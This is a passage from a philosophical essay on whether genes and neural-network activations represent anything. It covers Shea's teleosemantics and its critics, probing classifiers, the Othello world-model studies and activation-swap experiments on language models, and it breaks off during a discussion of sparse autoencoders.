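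The second condition needs the most explanation, because a new mutation has no connection with where the ground rubs a bird. Selection creates that connection. Suppose half of a species' populations live in cold places and half in warm ones. At first, version A makes up half of the copies of a gene in every population, so an A picked at random is equally likely to have come from either climate. If A helps animals in the cold and harms them in the warm, selection might raise its share to 90 per cent in the cold populations and reduce it to 10 per cent in the warm ones. An A picked at random would then have a 0.9 chance of coming from the cold.

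In the ostrich example, if the ground rubs every bird being compared in the same two places, the probability of rubbing there is already 1, and G can't raise it. G carries the information only relative to a wider range of birds, or of surroundings in which selection might have acted.

The other two conditions are easier to meet. Ostriches have G today because their ancestors with G had calluses where the ground rubbed them, and the calluses were useful only because of the rubbing. Shea therefore gives G the indicative content that there will be rubbing at these places. He also gives it the imperative content to produce calluses there, though the four conditions don't cover imperatives. Either content can fail without the other. If the birds' anatomy changed so that the ground no longer rubbed those places, the indicative content would be false even in a chick that grew perfect calluses. If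 a chick were too ill or hungry to grow calluses, the imperative content would go unfulfilled even if the ground rubbed those places.

On this account, a whole episode of natural selection produces the representation. DNA is the vehicle that carries the result from parent to offspring, and each animal develops from its own copy. Shea compares this to a television cable that runs down a street, with a decoder in each house.

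A gene that became common by chance, or because it sits next to a useful one on the chromosome, has no content, however large its effects. The faulty version of the PAH gene causes intellectual disability in people who eat an ordinary diet, but it is not an instruction to produce disability unless selection favoured it for doing so. A gene's content can also concern other animals. If a trait is advantageous only while it is rare in the population, Shea holds that the gene for it represents that the trait is rare.

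All this assumes that DNA has the function of passing traits down the generations, rather than just happening to be good at it. Shea's evidence is that even single-celled organisms correct and repair their DNA, and that the genetic code limits the damage from common copying errors. For instance, CGT codes for arginine, and still does if its last letter changes. This is good evidence that selection has improved DNA as a means of inheritance, even if DNA first became one by accident.

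### Cues from genes and cues from the surroundings

The water flea *Daphnia pulex* grows defensive armour if it detects a chemical that predators leave in the water. Few biologists object to saying that its development uses information about predators. Shea thinks the ostrich does the same with a gene instead of a chemical. He calls this "reading" the gene, but he means only that development evolved by natural selection to respond suitably to something that correlates with a fact that matters. Much of what affects an animal doesn't qualify. Brown bears in Romania have bluish-purple muzzles in late summer because they eat blueberries, but matching the colour of the berries doesn't benefit them.

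Shea argues that a single ostrich's genes indicate the surroundings of its ancestors. One might object that this information lies in how common each version of a gene is across a population, and an ostrich has only its own genes. In reply, Shea imagines a cell that senses temperature by making equal amounts of two compounds, one of which lasts longer below 20°C and the other above. The proportions left in the cell indicate the temperature. A single molecule picked at random also indicates it, though less reliably, and one animal's genes indicate its ancestors' surroundings in the same way.

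His main evidence concerns species that could use either kind of cue. Suppose a plant does best as a bush on cool mountainsides and as a tree in warm valleys. A seedling could develop according to the temperature when it sprouts or according to which version of a gene it has. Suppose the temperature is clear in 60 per cent of cases and is then right 95 per cent of the time, but is right only half the time in the other cases. A seedling that relies on temperature alone takes the right form 77 per cent of the time. If the gene is right 80 per cent of the time, relying on it alone is slightly better. But a seedling that follows the temperature when it is clear, and the gene when it isn't, takes the right form 89 per cent of the time.

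In 2006 Leimar and two colleagues published a model of this kind of choice. Species in the model evolved to rely more on a cue the more reliable it was, and some settled permanently on using both cues. The genetic cue was more reliable when selection was strong and when populations in different places rarely interbred. Interbreeding made it less reliable because, for example, pollen from the valley would bring tree genes up the mountain.

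Lind and Johansson's 2007 study of common frogs on 14 islands fits the model. Frogs developed faster on islands where ponds dried up sooner. On islands where the ponds varied more, the frogs were better at adjusting their speed of development when the researchers simulated a drying pond. Lind and Johansson attributed this to the reliability of the cues, since a frog's genes are a good guide to its pond only if the ponds on its island are similar.

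The mother's environment can be a third source of information. The herb *Campanulastrum americanum* does best as an annual in a sunny gap and as a biennial in the shade. Its pollen travels too far for genes to be a good guide to where a seed will land, but the seeds fall near the mother plant. The offspring follow a cue that reflects how much light their mother had.

These cases support the claim that genes carry information which development uses, but they don't clearly support the claim that genes represent anything. Reliability is a matter of correlation, so a sceptic can accept the whole explanation of the frogs without saying that any gene is true or false. Shea is probably right that a description without information would miss the alternatives that selection acted on, but correlational information would be enough to capture them. He concedes that one can always replace talk of genetic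 representation with talk of the correlations, functions and history behind it, but argues that the replacement would explain less well.

The idea of error explains more in some of these cases than in others. If the ground stopped rubbing ostriches in those two places, they would have two useless patches of thick skin, and calling G false would explain nothing more. This case is little better than that of the thermostat strip, which had one effect on one switch. A gene that determines whether a plant grows as a bush or a tree is a stronger candidate for representing something. Suppose a seed with the mountain version lands in a valley, and the plant stays low, is shaded out by its neighbours and flowers at the wrong time. A biologist can explain all three failures by the fact that the plant developed as if it were on a mountain.

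### Other accounts of genetic meaning

John Maynard Smith's 2000 paper revived the debate. He held that genes carry information because natural selection favoured them for their effects, and because the relation between DNA triplets and the amino acids they code for is arbitrary, like that between a word and its meaning. He needed the second point because natural selection also favoured hearts for their effects, but hearts don't carry information.

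According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eva Jablonka holds that something carries information if a receiver has evolved a response to it and changes in its form lead to corresponding changes in the receiver. DNA meets these conditions, but so do alarm calls, recipes, the length of the day and the look of the sky. Jablonka accepts that genes therefore have no special status. Her account easily explains how a plant can use day length to time its flowering, but it is less clear that day length can ever misrepresent the season.

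Bergstrom and Rosvall (2008), in *The transmission sense of information*, start from the engineer's problem of sending a message. They define an object as conveying information if its function is to reduce an observer's uncertainty by means of its sequence. They think philosophers should have looked for information in what passes from parent to offspring, rather than between genes and traits. DNA is well suited to storing and sending sequences because it packs a long sequence into a small space, is easy to copy, can be extended indefinitely and is chemically stable. Air temperature doesn't meet the definition, but some chemical tags on DNA do, since their main function seems to be to carry information between generations.

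This also gives information a direction, although mutual information is symmetric. If W affects X, and X alone affects Y, then

I(W; X) ≥ I(W; Y)

so Y can't carry more information about W than X does. Suppose that an A gives a 0.9 chance of a cold climate, and that one copy in ten then changes into the other version by mistake. An A among the copies gives only a 0.82 chance of cold. Copying can lose information about the ancestors' climate but can't add any, and only further selection can do that.

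The transmission sense of information explains why biologists treat DNA differently from temperature, but it doesn't make DNA a representation. Bergstrom and Rosvall compare DNA to a compact disc, which can carry a weather report or a list of random numbers equally well. Reading either one reduces the receiver's uncertainty about the sequence on the disc, but only the weather report is about something other than that sequence.

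### Whether a gene's history can affect development

Two ostriches could have the same version of the callus gene, one by inheritance from a long line of ancestors and the other by a new mutation. Both would grow calluses by the same chemical steps. Stotz and Griffiths take Shea's theory to imply that only the inherited gene has content. Since this makes no difference to how either bird develops, they call such content "causally inert". The Swampman thought experiment raises the same difficulty for theories of the mind.

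Shea could reply that his conditions, as worded, apply to types of state, and the new gene is of the same type as the old one. But that reply doesn't cover the first ostrich ever to have the mutation, whose gene produced calluses without any history of selection.

Shea's better reply is to separate how a bird develops from why the result suits its surroundings. The chemical steps explain how the calluses form in both birds, but not why they form where the ground will rub. In the first mutant they form there by luck, while in the bird that inherited the gene they form there because selection favoured calluses in that place.

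This is a good reply to the charge that content explains nothing, but the explanation may come from the gene's history rather than its content. Suppose two keys open the same door. A locksmith copied one from the original, and somebody filed the other at random and got lucky. Both turn the lock in the same way, and the first key's history explains why it fits, but we don't need to say that it represents the lock. Similarly, the history of the ostrich's gene explains the match whether or not we add that the gene has content.

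Stotz and Griffiths also object that inheritance has to come before selection. Natural selection can favour calluses only if offspring already tend to inherit them, and on Shea's theory the gene has no content about calluses at that stage. So its content can't be what first makes offspring resemble their parents. Shea can accept this, since he requires only that gene and trait correlate at the time of selection.

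On this view, a gene acquires content gradually. If animals with a new version of the gene leave 10 per cent more offspring than the others, that version takes about 48 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the population to half (treating each animal as having a single copy). No particular generation is the first in which the gene represents something, just as a new species doesn't begin in a particular generation.

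### Readers and senders

The ribosome responds to the triplet CGT by adding arginine, but no single mechanism responds to a gene by making a callus. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Shea quotes, thinks it "adventurous" to treat the whole of development as one consumer that responds to the gene. He asks whether we have any reason to believe in such a consumer apart from wanting genes to have a richer content.

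Shea replies that the same sprawling process also responds to cues from outside the organism. The chemical in the water doesn't act on a single armour-making device in *Daphnia* either, yet biologists say the flea's development uses information about predators. So Godfrey-Smith can't easily reject genetic cues while accepting environmental ones. But he could decide that neither kind of cue has a proper reader, and that both merely carry information and have useful effects.

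The fact that a trait has many causes besides genes isn't a good objection to the claim that genes code for it. Wheeler (2007), in *Traits, Genes, and Coding*, points out that a computer program is a set of instructions even though it does almost nothing without an operating system. A problem arises when the other causes account for the feature that the instructions were supposed to explain. Gravity, for instance, affects how material settles in a vertebrate's egg, and so helps to determine which cells become what. If a theory of coding implied that gravity also codes for the body, Wheeler would conclude that the theory's conditions for coding were too weak.

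Pridmore, in *Representation in the genome*, takes a middle position. He argues that genes send messages to the ribosomes about which proteins to make, and that these messages represent both the proteins and the conditions the proteins have to deal with. But he thinks a gene for yellow seeds in peas doesn't represent yellow seeds, because no single consumer receives that message. Wheeler likewise thinks that nobody has satisfactorily extended the idea of coding from proteins to traits. He also argues that messenger RNA, not DNA, does the coding, because cells can cut and rejoin the RNA copy before they use it.

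This compromise fits the chemistry, but it leaves little for the representation to explain. If the ribosome's only response to CGT is to add arginine, then an error in the triplet explains one wrong amino acid, which the chemistry already explains. The notion of error is most useful for whole traits, such as those of a mountain bush growing in a valley, but it is hardest to find a reader for those.

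According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Godfrey-Smith and Arnon Levy have both argued that genetic information has no real sender. Godfrey-Smith suggests that genes may be more like cues than signals. An alarm call is a signal because it evolved to affect those who hear it, whereas a footprint is only a cue because animals didn't evolve to leave footprints for others to follow. Nautilus' *Is DNA the Language of the Book of Life* quotes him saying more bluntly that genes "weren't made as part of an act of communication" and so don't literally represent anything.

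Shea's sender, natural selection, is certainly a strange one. A bee dances because dancing helped other bees to find food, but natural selection doesn't occur because it helps anyone to find out about the climate. On the other hand, Shea's four conditions require only a consumer. A mouse's memory of where it found food wasn't made in an act of communication either, and few people would reject it as a representation for that reason. So the lack of a sender counts against treating the genome as a letter from the past, but it doesn't show that a gene can't represent. (Brett Calcott and Ronald Planer avoid the problem in another way, by treating genes as the senders and receivers of information and not as the messages.)

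### Information as a useful fiction

Levy, in *Information in Biology*, thinks that biologists who speak of signals and messages in cells are using a metaphor, often without noticing. The metaphor is still useful because it helps them reason about real causes. A biologist who says that cells "know" where they are means that the cells respond differently to different concentrations of a chemical, as in Wolpert's French flag model.

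Levy's argument depends on how widely biologists use the language of information. They describe hormones as signals, and say that cells share information when charged particles pass through the narrow channels between them. Hormones aren't usually inherited, so a theory that limits information to systems of inheritance leaves them out. Biologists also use this language to describe how something works now. To test whether a chemical provides positional information, they remove it and see whether the embryo develops abnormally. They can learn what the chemical does this way without asking what selection favoured it for.

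The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks. Shea limits *inherited* representation to systems of inheritance, but his four general conditions don't mention inheritance. Insulin might meet them, since cells respond to it by using more glucose, and that response is useful only when there is enough glucose in the blood. The second half is more persuasive as an account of what biologists mean, but it doesn't settle whether genes have content, because people can speak loosely about something that really does have content.

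### Whether an arbitrary code must have a meaning

Maynard Smith also argued that the code is arbitrary, because different adapter molecules would have produced a different code. Ulrich Stegmann has examined several ways to define this arbitrariness precisely and thinks that most of them would make many other chemical relations arbitrary too. He accepts that the code is arbitrary in one sense. A triplet needs certain chemical properties to specify an amino acid, but no principle of chemistry determines which properties go with which amino acid. He denies that this arbitrariness gives genes any meaning.

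Ronald Planer and David Kalkman add that "arbitrary" can mean two things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. It can mean that something else would have done the same job, or that a signal doesn't resemble what it stands for. Words are arbitrary in both ways, so the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Arbitrariness isn't enough for representation, whether it means that a mapping could have been different or that the things it connects don't resemble each other. An electrician can wire a light switch so that either up or down turns the light on, and the switch doesn't resemble the light, but its position needn't be about anything. Lack of resemblance isn't necessary for representation either, since a map represents a town partly by sharing its layout. So the arbitrariness of the genetic code is no reason to think that the codon CGT means something.

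### Proximate and ultimate information

Biologists distinguish proximate questions, about how something works, from ultimate ones, about why it evolved. Stotz and Griffiths divide information the same way. Crick information is proximate, because changing a triplet changes the protein regardless of the gene's history, whereas the content in Shea's theory is ultimate, because it depends on what selection favoured. Stotz and Griffiths think many philosophers mistakenly define the proximate kind in terms of the ultimate kind.

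Griffiths connects the two with what he calls adaptive information, which is Shea's idea without the history of selection. A cause of development carries adaptive information if it correlates with something in the surroundings and affects development in a way that helps the organism suit them, as the chemical that makes *Daphnia* grow armour does. If selection then preserves the system because it worked, the adaptive information also becomes inherited information. Similarly, a trait can be useful from the start but is an adaptation only once selection has favoured it. Inherited information can also remain after the adaptive information is lost. For example, a gene that no longer works may keep a sequence that once specified a protein, which Stotz and Griffiths suggest calling "vestigial Crick information".

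If Griffiths is asking how the calluses grow and Shea is asking why they suit the ground, then Shea's view can be right even though a gene's history has no effect inside the embryo. The two can also agree that a new mutation works exactly like an old gene.

They still disagree about whether ultimate information helps to explain how individual animals develop. Shea suggests, for example, that the membrane around a cell's nucleus may have evolved to keep DNA intact for later stages of development. He may be right, but a membrane can protect a DNA sequence even if the sequence is neither true nor false.

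The distinction also doesn't show that either kind of information amounts to representation. Proximate information can't be false, any more than a tree's ring count can. Adaptive information has the same problem. Shea could say that a gene was wrong because its history determined what ought to be the case, but Griffiths has removed the history. Griffiths could appeal to fitness instead, since a flea that grows armour where there are no predators may be wasting its resources, but he would need some further reason to count that waste as a falsehood.

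### If the sceptics are right

If the sceptics are right, the genome stores sequences, passes them on and guides the building of a body without representing anything about the body's surroundings. In this respect it is like a key, though far more complex. A key's notches store a pattern that a locksmith can copy onto a new key, and they guide the pins in the lock. A bad copy won't open the door, but it doesn't misrepresent the lock. On this view, a genome can likewise produce a body that doesn't suit its surroundings without misrepresenting them.

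If building a body counts as behaviour, the genome would then be a counterexample to the third premise, that an information-carrying state which guides behaviour represents. A close match between an organism and its surroundings would also be poor evidence of representation, since ostriches match the ground very well before they have touched it and would do so without representing it. Finding a lasting change in a mouse's brain that correlates with where the mouse found food, and that steers the mouse back there, would show no more about that change than biologists already know about genes.

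Someone who doubts that genes represent anything could still believe that the mouse represents the food, but would need to point to something the mouse does that the genome doesn't. One candidate is changing its behaviour after a mistake. When Xu and colleagues' mice found nothing at site B, most of them set off for site A. An ostrich can't revise its callus gene if the ground no longer rubs it there, and its descendants will hatch with the same calluses until selection or chance changes the gene.

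## What the internal states of trained networks carry and use

A language model can't change its weights while people are using it, just as an ostrich can't change its callus gene. Suppose a model's training text describes a bridge as open, and the bridge closes a month after training ends. If a user mentions the closure, the model can suggest other routes for the rest of that conversation, because its activations depend on everything the user has written. But every new conversation starts from the same weights, so the model will still recommend the bridge to the next user.

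### Weights compared with a genome

Weights are like a genome in that they last from one use to the next and come from a long process that kept what worked. They also do nothing until a computer runs them, just as DNA is inert in a test tube.

But natural selection has to wait for random mutations, whereas training calculates which way to move each weight. (As Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes, something closer to natural selection happens to whole models, since the less successful ones soon fall out of use.)

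A genome also helps to build a body separate from its DNA, whereas a network's weights are themselves the strengths of its connections. The weights are therefore more like the synapses of an adult brain. Training sets a large language model's weights directly, without anything like the small g-network in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments.

Whether weights have content may be a separate question from whether activations do. A network's weights stay the same while it is in use, so they carry no information about anything that varies between inputs, such as whether the present input is in Spanish or French. They carry information only relative to the weights that training on other text would have produced, much as the ostrich's gene carried information only relative to a wider range of birds. If weights represent anything, they more likely represent a standing fact, such as which city is the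 capital of France, than a fact about the present input. Activations vary with the input, so a pattern of them could represent one passage correctly and misrepresent the next.

The weights clearly satisfy the first premise, that something inside persists between the experience and the later behaviour. What a model picks up during a conversation is a less clear case. The user's remark about the bridge affects later answers through the activations, but a computer can discard these and recompute them from the transcript, in which case only the text persists.

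It is also hard to say which weights, if any, represent the capital of France. Ramsey objected to tacit knowledge on the grounds that producing the right answers isn't enough to establish a representation. To show that a particular network's weights contain one, someone would have to find a part of them that does the same job in many different answers, as the stored 0.7 did for the robot with the sticky door. Activations are easier to test, because a researcher can compare the ones that Spanish and French passages produce.

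### What a probe shows

The usual tool is the probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) describes as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal states. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network's activations carry information about whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She runs 1,000 sentences through the network, half with singular subjects and half with plural, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a small probe on 800 of these records, labeled with the right answers, and tests it on the other 200.

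Harding explains how the result puts a lower limit on the information. If Z is the property and h the activations, then

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) ≥ H(Z) − L

where L is the probe's average loss, which is high when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. Singular and plural are equally common here, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If the loss on new sentences is 0.4 bits, the activations carry at least 0.6 bits about the subject. The limit works in one direction only. If the probe fails, a better one might still succeed.

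A probe's success is also limited evidence about the network. The network computed its activations from the sentence, so they can't carry more information about the subject than the sentence does, and if information were the only measure, the raw text would be at least as good a place to look. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* asks whether a successful probe has revealed something about the network or has just learned the task itself. For this reason many researchers prefer linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results. A linear probe can't work out much grammar itself, so if it succeeds, the network has probably worked out most of it. *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* adds that the more a probe can compute, the weaker the evidence it gives about the network.

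Even a simple probe may use features other than the concept it is meant to detect. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, 2022) proves that this is likely even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. If plural subjects tend to come in longer sentences, for instance, a probe for plural subjects may partly measure sentence length.

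A probe therefore tests only the second premise, that the state carries information. It doesn't show whether the network uses that information, just as a forester can tell a tree's age from its rings even if nothing in the tree uses them.

### Harding's criteria and the test for use

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

1. *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
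2. *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding means these as building blocks that different theories can share, not as a complete definition. The second requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations so that probes can no longer decode the property's value, while leaving other information intact, and then lets the computation continue. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the loss of that information.

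Harding gives the example of a model that has to continue "the man with the children". At first it gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the researcher's change to the model has removed the information that the subject is singular, the model should then give each verb about 50 per cent. If it switched to 99 per cent for "was" and 1 per cent for "were", its output would have changed, but it would still be matching the verb to a singular subject.

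The test for error starts from a mistake by the network. Suppose that BERT, an early language model from Google, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it is treating "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. A sceptic who describes this repair without saying that the original activations were wrong has no particular reason to expect that "noun", rather than some other value, would be the one that helped.

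Harding admits that no real experiment meets this standard exactly. Probes only approximate how the rest of the network uses its activations, and nobody can check that a change has left every other property alone. Kumar's proof adds another problem, since removing what a probe detects may remove something other than the concept and leave the concept in place.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts something close to the first two criteria but drops the third. He imagines a traveller who uses an accurate map of Toronto with a reversed compass and reliably fails. He also imagines a map that is right only about the highways, which works well for a driver who never leaves them. So accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. This is true, but it counts only against the idea that errors alone explain failures. Harding requires only that an error be possible,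 and both maps meet that requirement.

Yetman's other disagreement with Harding is more persuasive. Harding defines representation relative to one task, but Yetman points out that a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other. This requirement is close to the condition that separated the honeybee's dance from the firing pin, since one error in the dance explained many different failures.

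### The Othello network

The best-known early test of this used Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move turns over any opposing discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained to predict a legal next move from transcripts of games, which listed only the squares the players chose, such as A4 or E6. The network received no rules and no picture of a board.

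According to Yetman, the network's moves were legal 99.99 per cent of the time. It might have done this by storing sequences it had seen, each with a suitable next move, like the robot with the list. The researchers therefore trained it again on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games. When they tested it on games of every kind, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal, although a simple list could not have covered the missing quarter.

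Yetman considers a more complex list, used by a translation program that sorts words by the pairs of letters in them. The program has no entry for "kitty", but the word shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so the program gives the French for "kitten". Yetman argues that the stored letter patterns would then be representations of features of the input. This conclusion is premature, because a pattern that leads to only one French word does little more than trigger that word, as a firing pin triggers a shot. But a list of this kind is also a poor explanation of the Othello case, because a single move can turn over discs in several directions and so change which moves are legal all over the board.

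Behaviour alone can't show which internal state produces it, so the researchers also examined the network's activations. A fairly powerful probe could decode what was on each square from the activations, while linear probes did much worse. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's reading of a square changed, and the network's predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal with that square changed. This was evidence that the network used the information about the board in its activations, though it depended on a probe capable of computing some of that information itself.

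*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed most of this worry by changing the question. A linear probe can read the board well if it looks for discs that belong to the player about to move, instead of looking for black discs. The two are easy to convert into each other, but not for a linear probe:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
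| **Mover's disc** | black | white |
| **Opponent's disc** | white | black |

This is the same pattern as the red and white flowers. Let m be 1 for the mover's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe with access to m and t gives each disc the score am + bt + c, and it works only if black discs score above zero and white ones below. The two possible scores for a black disc, a + b + c and −a − b + c, add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two for a white disc, a − b + c and −a + b + c, also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. Since c can't be both, no such probe can separate black discs from white ones. Someone who looked only for black and white could wrongly conclude that the network's activations had no simple code for the board.

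Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without training on labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features. This strengthens the case for the second premise, that such networks carry information about the board. Support for the third premise comes from the interventions, since an altered square affects several moves at once.

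The best-known version of the Othello network was trained on games that a computer generated by choosing legal moves at random, so no physical discs were involved. If its activations represent anything, they represent the position that the rules of Othello assign to a list of moves. Yetman leaves open whether larger language models represent only features of text or also features of the wider world. He does argue that they aren't just look-up tables, citing, among other cases, an experiment on colour by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a language model sixty examples that paired colour codes with colour names from one part of the spectrum, then asked about another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. When they rotated the whole set, so that every pairing was wrong but the distances between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36 per cent.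 With random pairings it was 13 per cent.

### Good predictions without a coherent model

In some games, a high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence than in Othello that a network tracks the board. In Connect Four, a player can drop a disc into any of seven columns that isn't full. A program that ignored the board and picked columns at random would make no illegal moves until some column had six discs in it, so it could still score well.

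Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised stricter tests for worlds that have finitely many states and change in a fixed way with each move. For example, two taxi routes that end at the same corner can be continued with exactly the same series of turns, while routes that end at different corners usually can't. A model with a coherent street plan should treat the first pair of routes alike and the second pair differently. Tests that check only the next turn can miss a model's failure to tell two corners apart, since the corners may allow the same next turn and differ three turns later.

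Vafa and colleagues applied new tests of networks' models of the world to navigation, game playing and logic puzzles. In all three, the networks did well on existing tests, but the new tests showed that their models were far less coherent than those results suggested. The navigation networks had learned from taxi journeys in Manhattan, and the map that best fitted their output included streets that don't exist. This fault can stay hidden on ordinary journeys, but a related task, such as handling a detour, can expose it.

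Vafa and other colleagues took a different approach in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They start from a suggested world model, which is a set of states and a rule φ that assigns a state to each input x. They then give the network a small new task whose answers depend only on the state:

y = g(φ(x))

The examples are consistent with many possible answers for other inputs, so the network's answers to those inputs show how it groups them. If it groups them by state, it should give the same answer to two inputs with the same state. In one experiment, a network trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths well, but it failed to apply Newton's laws when researchers adapted it to predict the forces on the planets.

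These results are consistent with the second premise, because an incoherent model still carries a good deal of information. They matter for the third premise because a network may do well by using many local rules, each useful in its own range of cases, and then no single state's error would explain failures elsewhere. The results are also consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which gives no guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate goals.

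### Networks that draw the same picture

Two networks can produce exactly the same output but be organised quite differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) shows this with networks that each draw one picture. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns the shade at that point, so the output of any unit inside it can also be drawn as a picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked, let a program vary them, and picked again. The researchers trained other networks in the ordinary way to reproduce the same images.

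In one picture, a skull, changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or close an eye, whereas similar changes to the trained network tended to distort the whole face. The researchers call the trained network's organisation "fractured" and "entangled". A network is fractured when it computes one thing separately in several places, and entangled when things that should be independent affect each other.

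As a simpler example of fracture, suppose two networks draw the same face, with eyes centred 2 cm to the left and right of the middle. The first network ignores the sign of the horizontal coordinate x and draws an eye wherever |x| is close to 2. The second is fractured, with separate rules for x close to 2 and x close to −2. Changing a 2 to a 3 moves both eyes outwards in the first face, but only one eye in the second, which becomes lopsided. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two sets of inner states can match on everything anyone observes and still respond differently when someone intervenes.

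The first network has one state that represents how far apart the eyes are, and the second has none. So the third premise can be true of one network and false of another that produces exactly the same output, and no test of that output can distinguish them. These are tiny networks that draw one picture each, and people selected by taste, so we can't conclude that selection generally produces better-organised networks than training does. The study hypothesises that large models are also fractured and entangled.

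### One change and many answers

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a much larger set of interventions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. They compare these states to what neuroscientists call a global workspace, a small store of information that many parts of the brain can draw on. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the idea by contrasting adjusting one's posture, which happens unnoticed, with deliberately planning where to shop.

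Their method starts from effects instead of correlations. For each layer ℓ they calculate

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the set of activations at layer ℓ for the word in position t, and h_final,t′ is the set at the last layer for the same word or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first affects the second, and E means an average over positions in a thousand texts. Combining this average with the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for each word, gives a direction in the activations for every word in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at that position or a later one. Averaging filters out changes that have this effect only because of something peculiar to one text.

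Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the direction for "spider" is strongly active in the model's middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They also tested 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, replacing the direction for that step with one for a random alternative. The model gave the answer that matched the alternative in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

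Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer at that point. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" already has some "8" mixed into it, so that the swap changes the answer directly.

Another experiment, by Gurnee and colleagues, comes closest to the test that the honeybee's dance passed. They made the same swap in the model's internal state, from "France" to "China", for several questions about France. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Anyone who knew that this one state was wrong could have predicted all three mistakes. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It failed mostly where the concept's direction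 was already weak, above all for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or its working state for "seven" doesn't match the direction for the word "seven".

The study also shows that a model can carry information during a task without using it for that task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" direction had been active in both tasks, but the model used it only to name the author. To continue the passage, it evidently used other information about the language, which the swap didn't change.

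In another test the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, breaking each line in about the right place. It must have used some information about line length, yet no numbers appeared among the active words, and swapping numbers in the forties for ones in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46, or 65 after the swap. So a state that the model can't put into words can still guide its behaviour.

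Most of what a probe picks up can correlate with a concept without doing much to produce the network's answer, which should worry anyone who relies on probes. For 90 questions with a middle step, the researchers built an ordinary probe for the unspoken concept and split its direction into two parts. The part that a few word directions could account for made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the word directions were held fixed.

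Anthropic invited outside commentaries, published as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, repeated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are public. He is persuaded that models have some such working memory, but not of all the details, and he thinks the word directions only approximate it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache have reservations about the comparison with the brain. For example, about 25 word directions can be active at once, while human working memory holds three or four items, though they suspect that many of the 25 are facets of the same idea. These reservations matter much more for the claim that models have a workspace than for the claim that their states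 represent something.

These swaps are good evidence for the third premise in the amended form, at least for some activations in some models. The swaps create errors, whereas Harding's test for misrepresentation would start with a mistake the model had made on its own and check whether correcting the state fixes the mistake.

### Whether the units belong to the network or the analyst

Gurnee and colleagues take their units from the model's vocabulary. Many other researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Each feature is a fixed pattern of activations, present in varying strength, that researchers hope will match one concept the original model uses.

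Accurate rewriting can't guarantee this. Suppose a network has only two activations, with values 3 and 1. One autoencoder might describe them as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), and another as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). Both descriptions are exact and use two features.

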